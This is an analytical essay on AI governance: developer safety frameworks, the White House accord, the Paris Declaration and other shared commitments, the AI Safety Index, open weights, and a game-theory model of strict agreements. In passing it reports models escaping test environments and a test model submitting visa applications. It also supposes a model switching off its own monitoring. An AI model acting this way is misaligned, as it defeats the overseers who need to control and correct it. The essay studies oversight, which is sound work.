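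The US government has intervened in model releases. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model on national security grounds, within days of its release. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited an early version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request. Federal pressure may also make outside review more common. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

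### Promises that depend on competitors

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models at acceptable levels whatever other developers did. If it could not build the safeguards in time, it would have to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with two lists. One covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals. The other contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

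Anthropic's reason was that total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

GovAI accepted the change, on balance, because it preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep. Zvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's defence is strong only if Anthropic would have abandoned its promise under pressure, which nobody can now test. Even if Anthropic would eventually have abandoned the promise, keeping it until then might have influenced employees and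 rivals.

OpenAI had already made some of its safeguards conditional on what its rivals did. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model that it judged a "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said that it would release nothing above "medium" risk.

Suppose two developers have similar models, and each has promised not to release until it has built a safeguard that takes three months. If one releases early, the other can argue that waiting achieves little, because anyone who wants the dangerous capability can already get it. This may be true of that release. But if every framework allows this exception, the first company to skip a safeguard lets all the others skip theirs.

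Anthropic's competitor clauses instead set out when it must be stricter. Anthropic must delay if it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It may end the delay once it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, Anthropic must match their safety and delay until it does. A weaker clause calls for a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but not necessarily for a delay.

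These clauses don't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless or secretive, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic would then have no firm duty to delay, although it promises to "strongly consider" a pause. The evidence requirements narrow the clauses further. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies, and a single secretive competitor could prevent it from concluding that "all" of them are safe.

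In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more optimistic about competition. He argues that good practices spread because rivals copy them to attract staff and customers, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. The spread of safety frameworks since 2023 fits his account. However, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or eliminated their commitments to pause, according to reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One reviewer blamed Anthropic for undermining frameworks across the industry, but OpenAI's conditional clause came ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, so Anthropic did not start the trend.

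### One model under several frameworks

A made-up example shows how much the choice of framework can matter. A developer uses a new model, Heron, to write code and run experiments. In a normal year, extra computing power and better algorithms together have the same effect as making the developer's training runs 9 times larger. The fastest rate it had sustained without much help from AI was 10 times a year, but in the year since Heron arrived, the rate has been 110 times.

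Anthropic's policy defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' progress in one. Annual gains multiply, so two years at the normal rate would give 9 × 9 = 81, and two years at the fastest earlier rate would give 10 × 10 = 100. Heron's developer has exceeded both figures, as the policy requires. Its staff and computing budget have grown no faster than usual, so automation is a plausible cause, and its researchers expect the acceleration to continue. Heron is far from replacing the research staff, since it can do only 60 percent of their tasks, but the developer needs to meet only one of the policy's two tests.

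Under Anthropic's policy, the developer has crossed the threshold for automated research. It would have to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for sabotage or security threats from people or models. It would also have to examine Heron's behaviour for signs of misalignment, run ambitious security projects, improve its own search for ways around its safeguards, and publish its findings subject to outside review. It would have to stop using Heron only if one of the competitor clauses applied.

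xAI would probably not have to act on the same result, because its framework has no procedure that would require it to. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI had no test data on AI research and development, so it might not even have measured the acceleration.

Suppose Heron is also unusually good at changing people's political opinions. Google DeepMind's framework covers manipulation, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds does. In 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating persuasion and chose to address it through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, has a section on harmful manipulation, probably because the EU's code of practice requires developers to assess it.

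Anthropic may since have reached the automated-research threshold. In August 2026 it reported that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

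On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share-offering prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement. Acting on a forecast makes sense because by the time acceleration shows up in the data, the research behind it is already over. But forecasts are harder to check, and Anthropic has kept some of its own confidential.

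Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and he still considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic had given up its commitment to pause alone nine months before it paused these releases, so its leaders can resume them whenever they choose.

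### How companies change their rules

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish each version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect, but no outsider can veto it.

Anthropic's change log (2026) shows how a company can revise its own rules. In 2024 the company finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed and lower-quality testing. That may well have been a good decision, but a company could not have extended a statutory deadline by itself. Anthropic also reworded its automated-research threshold in April and July 2026, only months before announcing that it had met the threshold. In the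 July revision, the company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap contains public goals that the company grades itself on and distinguishes from "hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this goal in October, almost three months early. Such goals can push a company to do difficult work, but the only penalty for missing one is embarrassment.

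OpenAI has one framework for its own safety practices, the Preparedness Framework, and another for legal compliance. The compliance framework, published in May 2026, describes how the company's practices match California's law and the EU's code (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go further. Anthropic also addresses statutory definitions in separate documents. This separation could limit what regulators can enforce, because a more ambitious promise in another document might fall outside California's law.

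OpenAI's Model Spec describes how models should behave rather than what the company must do. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Models must still work within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and remain subject to human oversight. The new approach may handle unforeseen cases better, but outsiders will find it harder to prove that a model broke a general value than a specific instruction.

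The Model Spec also affects oversight of decisions, because it shapes how a model behaves when customers use it. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, warns that developers could have "authority without consequence", since they do not know each customer's legal duties or bear all the consequences of a mistake. Wang would let developers control the release of dangerous capabilities but leave decisions about particular actions to the organisation that uses the model.

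### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes its index twice a year to put reputational pressure on companies. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. They used public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Each of the seven reviewers then graded the areas within their expertise, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the areas into an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

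| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Large gaps in score are probably informative, because a company with detailed thresholds differs from one with no framework. Small gaps are much less informative. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by a hundredth of a point, and the index lists OpenAI's grade as a C in its table but a C+ in its text.

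A more serious problem is that the institute had to assume the companies' official reports were true. A company with good private controls may get a poor grade if it discloses little, and one that describes its controls well but does not follow them could get a better grade than it deserves. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

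The institute also campaigns on the issues it grades. In *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), wrote that private AI companies "cannot be trusted to police themselves" and called for binding oversight. The outside reviewers assign the grades, but the institute selects the reviewers and indicators. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company might reasonably reject that call and still supervise its models well. These are only two of the 37 indicators, so they cannot explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but they make the index partly a measure of agreement with the institute.

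### Models that anyone can download

All these frameworks assume that the developer still controls its model. Some developers instead release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The four companies in the index that have no safety framework have all released open-weight models.

Many of the usual safeguards work only on the developer's own servers. Anthropic's protections against biological weapons include filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, special access for trusted users, and monitoring for misuse. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the filters, and the developer never sees the conversations. The model may still refuse dangerous requests because of its training, but the user can often remove these refusals with further training (fine-tuning). If the developer later discovers a dangerous capability, it can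 warn people and publish a safer version, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Anthropic's policy treats the theft of model weights as a route to catastrophe because a thief could run or modify the model without its safeguards. An open-weight release gives everyone that ability at once, so a framework can bind the developer only until release. A strict framework would require the developer to test versions it had deliberately fine-tuned to be dangerous, and would forbid release if they crossed a threshold.

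Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported in December that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Openness may not be the cause, because several of the companies that publish weights also have the weakest safety practices. Open weights also make one part of oversight easier, because researchers can examine the model without asking its developer, whereas METR needed Anthropic's cooperation and had to accept its redactions.

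If the start-up in the German college example had built its admissions agent on a downloaded model, the model's developer could not have cut off access or seen the forty wrongful rejections, and might never have learned that the college was using its model.

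## Which shared commitments exist, and whom do they bind?

A developer can rewrite its own safety framework, so governments have tried to get several developers to make the same promises. Six shared instruments matter most for human oversight. Four are voluntary and carry no penalty: the Seoul commitments of 2024, the Finnish-Norwegian call of September 2026, the White House's Joint Commitment of the same month, and the Paris Declaration of November 2026. The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, but companies use it to comply with a law that has fines. The sixth, a Council of Europe convention, is a treaty that binds states rather than companies.

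### The Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced the first joint commitments, made voluntarily by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought it notable that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including firms from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to describe the risks it would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. According to a report carried by Nordot, "trusted actors", possibly including governments, would define the thresholds. In practice, developers have mostly defined their own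 thresholds.

Several companies missed the deadline to publish their frameworks. GovAI counted 12 companies in all that had adopted one by early 2026, so at least four of the original 16 signatories had not. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu) still had none in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. The commitments included no penalty for missing it.

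It is harder to judge whether companies kept the promise not to build or release dangerous models. Several signatories have since weakened their own commitments to pause, although the Seoul text had no exception for competition. But a company that sets its own threshold can change it, so it could abandon most of what it promised without technically breaking the promise.

Still, the deadline probably did some good, since most of the large Western developers now have frameworks.

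### The code and the convention

Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it contains the provisions on loss of control and on who supervises risk inside the company.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included no Chinese company. The AI Act binds any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not it signed the code, so Meta has to show in some other way that it complies. The Commission can punish a breach of the code only if the same conduct also breaches the Act.

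The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it on the first day, but China has not signed it. The convention requires each party to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks, but leaves each state to decide what is adequate.

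The convention covers public authorities and private firms acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state can either apply the convention's duties or choose different measures with the same aims. States can also exempt activities that protect national security. The convention therefore does little to govern a private developer's in-house models unless a state decides that it should.

To be bound by these duties, a state must ratify the convention as well as sign it. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that Europe ratified a treaty in May, presumably this one. States that join must report to a conference of the parties, which cannot impose fines. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the convention is high on obligation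 but low on precision and delegation.

If the German college in the earlier example were public, its admissions agent would fall within the convention's scope. The forty rejected applicants would still have to rely on German and EU law, because the convention creates no court to hear their claims.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched their *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. It calls for human control and mandatory testing, and asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also wants UN members to explore an international institution, whose role could include convening states once AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

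Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 states signed the call, along with the president of the European Commission. The list that Finland's president published that day did not include the United States, China, Britain, France or Japan. Other leaders can still sign it.

The call has no deadlines or penalties, and no company signed it. Its signatories mostly ask others to act, and most frontier developers are based in the two large countries that were missing. The call is better understood as an attempt to put an international institution on the UN's agenda than as a rule about oversight.

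### The White House commitment

Eight days later, President Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord followed incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had got out of their test environments.

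The companies agreed to four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes almost in full:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
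- an external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

This is oversight of development, covering both training and release. It resembles a system of financial controls more than an off switch. None of the four layers requires a company to be able to stop a model or to publish its auditor's findings.

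The accord requires more change from some companies than from others. Anthropic's own policy already covers some of the accord's requirements, but xAI's framework had no oversight body, so an independent board committee would be a substantial change for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon both signed the White House commitments of 2023 but did not sign this accord.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could handle misuse of the models. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business claims and would be the obvious agency to pursue a company that broke a public promise.

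A task force called the Super Intelligence Force manages the accord. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it has no statutory authority and that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. One of its vice chairs is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and similar problems. The group did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, but its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications.

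That warning may have more force than the accord's text suggests. The Commerce Department had already made Anthropic suspend a model in June, so a company that ignored the task force would have reason to worry about its next release. But this informal pressure depends on who is in office, and what would trigger it isn't written down.

### What the new deadlines cover

The September text had no dates, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.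 The year-end plans must also cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the companies must hire an auditor by the end of the year but have no deadline for finishing the audit. There is also no deadline for putting the safeguards fully into practice. The companies are supposed to monitor how their models behave in "critical areas", but nobody has defined that term.

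The dates are more accurately described as nonbinding, since according to Faisal the White House wrote only that the companies "will aim" to meet the commitments. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) also calls the accord nonbinding, though it adds that the meeting gave the accord more "heft". LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the dates binding but adds that the repercussions for missing them are unknown.

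The dates are still useful because in January a journalist or member of Congress can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. But a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 30 December for an audit that starts in 2028. An auditor that the company chooses and pays may also not be fully independent.

### Praise and criticism

The accord's supporters disagree about whether it is enough. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called it a start, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed to regard the job as done and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Jensen Huang of Nvidia saw no conflict between safety and innovation. The vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according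 to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the task force's chair may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards.

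Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected the whole approach. Duball quotes him arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the harm from the companies' decisions falls on the public.

"Only" is probably too strong, because an auditor with good access could find a serious flaw that the company would want to fix even without a law. Pascal's argument is much more convincing where fixing the flaw would be expensive. The auditor would report it to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord gives nobody else the power to object if the board decides not to fix it.

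The signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Members of Congress have begun trying to do this, and Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal testing body require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". It has one Republican backer so far, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

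### The Paris Declaration

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026. It is the only one of the four voluntary instruments from 2024 onwards in which companies explicitly promised a way to shut models down, including during training and internal use.

The wording leaves the signatories considerable room. The text on Government.nl lists "restrictions" and "pauses" as examples alongside shutdowns, and the promise covers only operations within the developer's control. That excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models, which matters because the signatories include Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face, all closely associated with such models. The signatories acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but promised no particular remedy.

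The signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. That promise could be demanding in a country with such an authority, but the United States has no general AI regulator, so it is unclear whose standards Anthropic and OpenAI would have to follow at home. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. These conditions would allow them to continue much as before.

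The governments made more concrete promises. They agreed to give whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. Together with the companies, they also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. Outsiders could then compare tests from different countries, which is currently difficult. None of these promises has a date, and the declaration contains no penalties.

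### Who signed what

The first table shows which companies signed the voluntary instruments. The Seoul column covers only the original 16 signatories.

| Company | Seoul, May 2024 | Washington, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral | Yes | No | Yes |
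| Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Synthesia | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon, G42, IBM, Inflection, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed the documents in both Washington and Paris, so they have promised an external auditor and a shutdown mechanism. Google, Meta and xAI have promised only the auditor. No Chinese developer signed either document.

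Governments overlap more, but the most powerful ones are missing.

| Government | Finnish-Norwegian call (list of 21 September) | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes |
| France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | Yes | No |
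| United States, China | No | No |

In early December, companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed another set of commitments, the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse reports that the ten principles include keeping humans in control of AI systems, and that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

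Suppose that in March 2027 a Californian developer has signed every shared commitment open to it. Its staff find that a model they use in-house has switched off some of the software that monitors it. A product launch depends on the model, so the company keeps it running.

Under the Seoul commitments, the company would compare the risk with its own threshold and might find it acceptable. Under the White House accord, its safety team, auditor and board committee should all hear about the problem, but they might agree to wait until after the launch. Under the Paris Declaration, the company should have a way to shut the model down, but it never promised to do so in a case like this. Only the statutes could lead to a fine. California could seek one if the company had broken its own framework, and the Commission could seek a much larger one if the same model were on the EU market and posed systemic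 risk.

### Rival forums

Several international bodies now compete to host governments' discussions of shared rules. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess evidence but cannot set rules. One of the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, addressed a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what he and three company leaders proposed.

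Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and thought companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could monitor it and keep it safe. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Clement Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, had suffered a cyberattack involving an autonomous agent in July, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do.

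All four wanted better information about incidents, so incident reporting may be the easiest place to start. But the EU and the American states already have different reporting rules, and the White House task force is building another system. The Paris signatories have agreed to align how they classify incidents, but the US government is not one of them.

Unlike the other forums, the Security Council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member. But the United States and China are permanent members and can each veto any resolution, so the Council could impose an oversight rule only if both governments already accepted it. The September meeting produced speeches but no resolution.

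In July 2025 China proposed its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. It presented the organization as a way to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI with developing countries. This could appeal to the many states outside the main Western-led initiatives, but it could also leave the world with two sets of standards. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart, although both endorsed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

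The most technical forum is a network of government testing institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Its members develop and compare methods for testing models, and the Paris signatories want it to make results more comparable across countries. The network can give the American and British institutes a common way to measure whether a model evades its monitors, but it has no power to make a developer hand over the model or to act on a bad result.

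## Why do competing developers and states resist a common strict rule?

A developer can want every company to follow a strict oversight rule and still do better by breaking it while the others comply. States face the same temptation, though not with every rule. Governments that agree on a common form for reporting AI incidents, for example, have little reason to cheat. Game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps distinguish agreements that need enforcement from those that hold without it.

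### Two games

Suppose California and the EU each choose a form for reporting serious incidents. Each prefers its own form, but both care more about having comparable reports. In the table, California's number comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | EU uses the Californian form | EU uses the European form |
|---|---|---|
| California uses the Californian form | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| California uses the European form | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

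This is a coordination game because once both use the same form, neither gains by switching. If they settle on the Californian form, the EU gets 3, and it would get only 1 by going back to its own. The political scientist Arthur Stein, in *Coordination and collaboration*, describes coordination as self-enforcing. What he calls collaboration also requires ways to monitor cheating and secure compliance.

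Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have promised to delay every release until an outside evaluator confirms that staff can shut the model down.

| | Birch is strict | Birch is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is strict | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Alder is lax | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Alder and Birch face a prisoner's dilemma. If Birch is strict, Alder gets 4 by being lax and 3 by being strict. If Birch is lax, Alder gets 2 by being lax and 1 by being strict. Alder does better by being lax either way, and the same is true for Birch, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 if both had been strict.

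Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, criticised the tendency to treat every problem of cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma. People can also make the reverse mistake of treating a prisoner's dilemma as a coordination problem. For example, agreement on a reporting form is weak evidence that the same parties could agree to pause development.

The payoffs are assumptions that some people in the industry would dispute. Amodei's "Race to the Top" amounts to a claim that a strict company attracts staff and customers whom a lax one loses. If that effect were large enough, a company would do better by being strict whatever its rival did, and there would be no dilemma.

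### When a strict agreement can last

Alder and Birch compete for years, so cheating today could cost them cooperation later. Suppose that both start out strict, but that if either detects cheating, both are lax from the next round onwards. Whether this threat works depends on five quantities:

- T is the payoff to the lone lax side (here 4).
- R is the payoff to each side if both are strict (3).
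- P is the payoff to each side if both are lax (2).
- d is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1.
- q is the chance, in each round of cheating, that the other side detects it and cooperation ends.

A side that cheats for one round gains T − R. With probability q, the other side finds out, and the cheat then receives P instead of R in every later round. A loss of one unit in the next round is worth d today, a loss in the round after that is worth d², and so on. The whole series adds up to d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d). The expected loss from cheating is therefore q(R − P)d/(1 − d), and strictness holds if this is at least as large as the gain:

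q(R − P)d/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives

(R − P)dq ≥ (T − R)(1 − d)

The same condition also rules out cheating for more rounds, because a cheat who escapes detection faces the same choice again in the next round. The condition concerns only the temptation to cheat, so it does not include the payoff of 1 that a side gets when it alone is strict.

In this example, R − P and T − R both equal 1, so the condition becomes q ≥ (1 − d)/d.

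| Discount factor d | Lowest q at which strictness holds |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |

When d is 0.8, the agreement holds if an auditor catches one breach in four, but not if the auditor catches only one in five. When d is below 0.5, the agreement fails even if the auditor catches every breach.

The value of d depends on both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose each round has a 20 percent chance of ending the race for good, perhaps because one developer builds a system that no rival can match. Then d cannot exceed 0.8. If that chance rises to 40 percent, d cannot exceed 0.6, and the required chance of detection rises from a quarter to two-thirds. A side that expects to win for good has little reason to fear losing its rival's cooperation, because it does not expect to need it.

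Such a race probably also raises T, because the lax side gets a better chance at the prize. If T is 5 instead of 4, q has to be at least 0.5 when d is 0.8. When d is 0.6, q would have to be at least 1.33, which is impossible. The condition must hold for both sides, so the agreement fails if even one developer believes it is about to win.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, reaches similar conclusions with a model in which cheating is detected after a delay rather than by chance. No state would gain from cheating if others could detect it and respond instantly. But in this model, patience also delays agreement. States have to choose a deal before they can enforce it, and they usually disagree about which is best. The more they value the future, the more a better deal is worth to them and the longer they hold out for it. Halving the rate at which they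 discount the future doubles the expected delay before agreement. The governments best able to keep a strict AI treaty might therefore take the longest to agree on one.

If states expect any deal to be unenforceable, they have no reason to bargain seriously, and Fearon notes that they might as well concede with no intention of complying. This could partly explain why governments and companies sign sweeping declarations on human control that carry no penalties, although some signatories surely mean what they sign.

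### Do companies escape strict rules or spread them?

A developer that dislikes a rule may be able to avoid it legally through regulatory arbitrage. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares this to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax, and warns of a race to the bottom in AI safety. The article offers no data, and the clearest evidence comes from other technologies.

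In December 2016 California told Uber that it needed a permit to test self-driving cars on public roads. Uber refused to apply for one, California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. California's permit would have required Uber to report how often drivers had to take over from the software, though it might not have prevented the death.

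Columbia law professor Anu Bradford describes the opposite process in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), arguing that the EU can export strict rules without persuading any other government to adopt them. This works if the EU market is too valuable for companies to leave, the EU has capable regulators, and the rule covers something that cannot easily move, such as sales to European consumers. Companies must also find it cheaper to follow the strict rule everywhere than to make a separate European version. Apple, for example, switched its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in 2023, a year before an EU law required it.

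Microsoft and Facebook responded to the EU's data protection regulation in opposite ways in 2018. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which put them out of the law's reach. A large market does not guarantee that its rules will spread, and much depends on how easily a company can treat customers differently by location.

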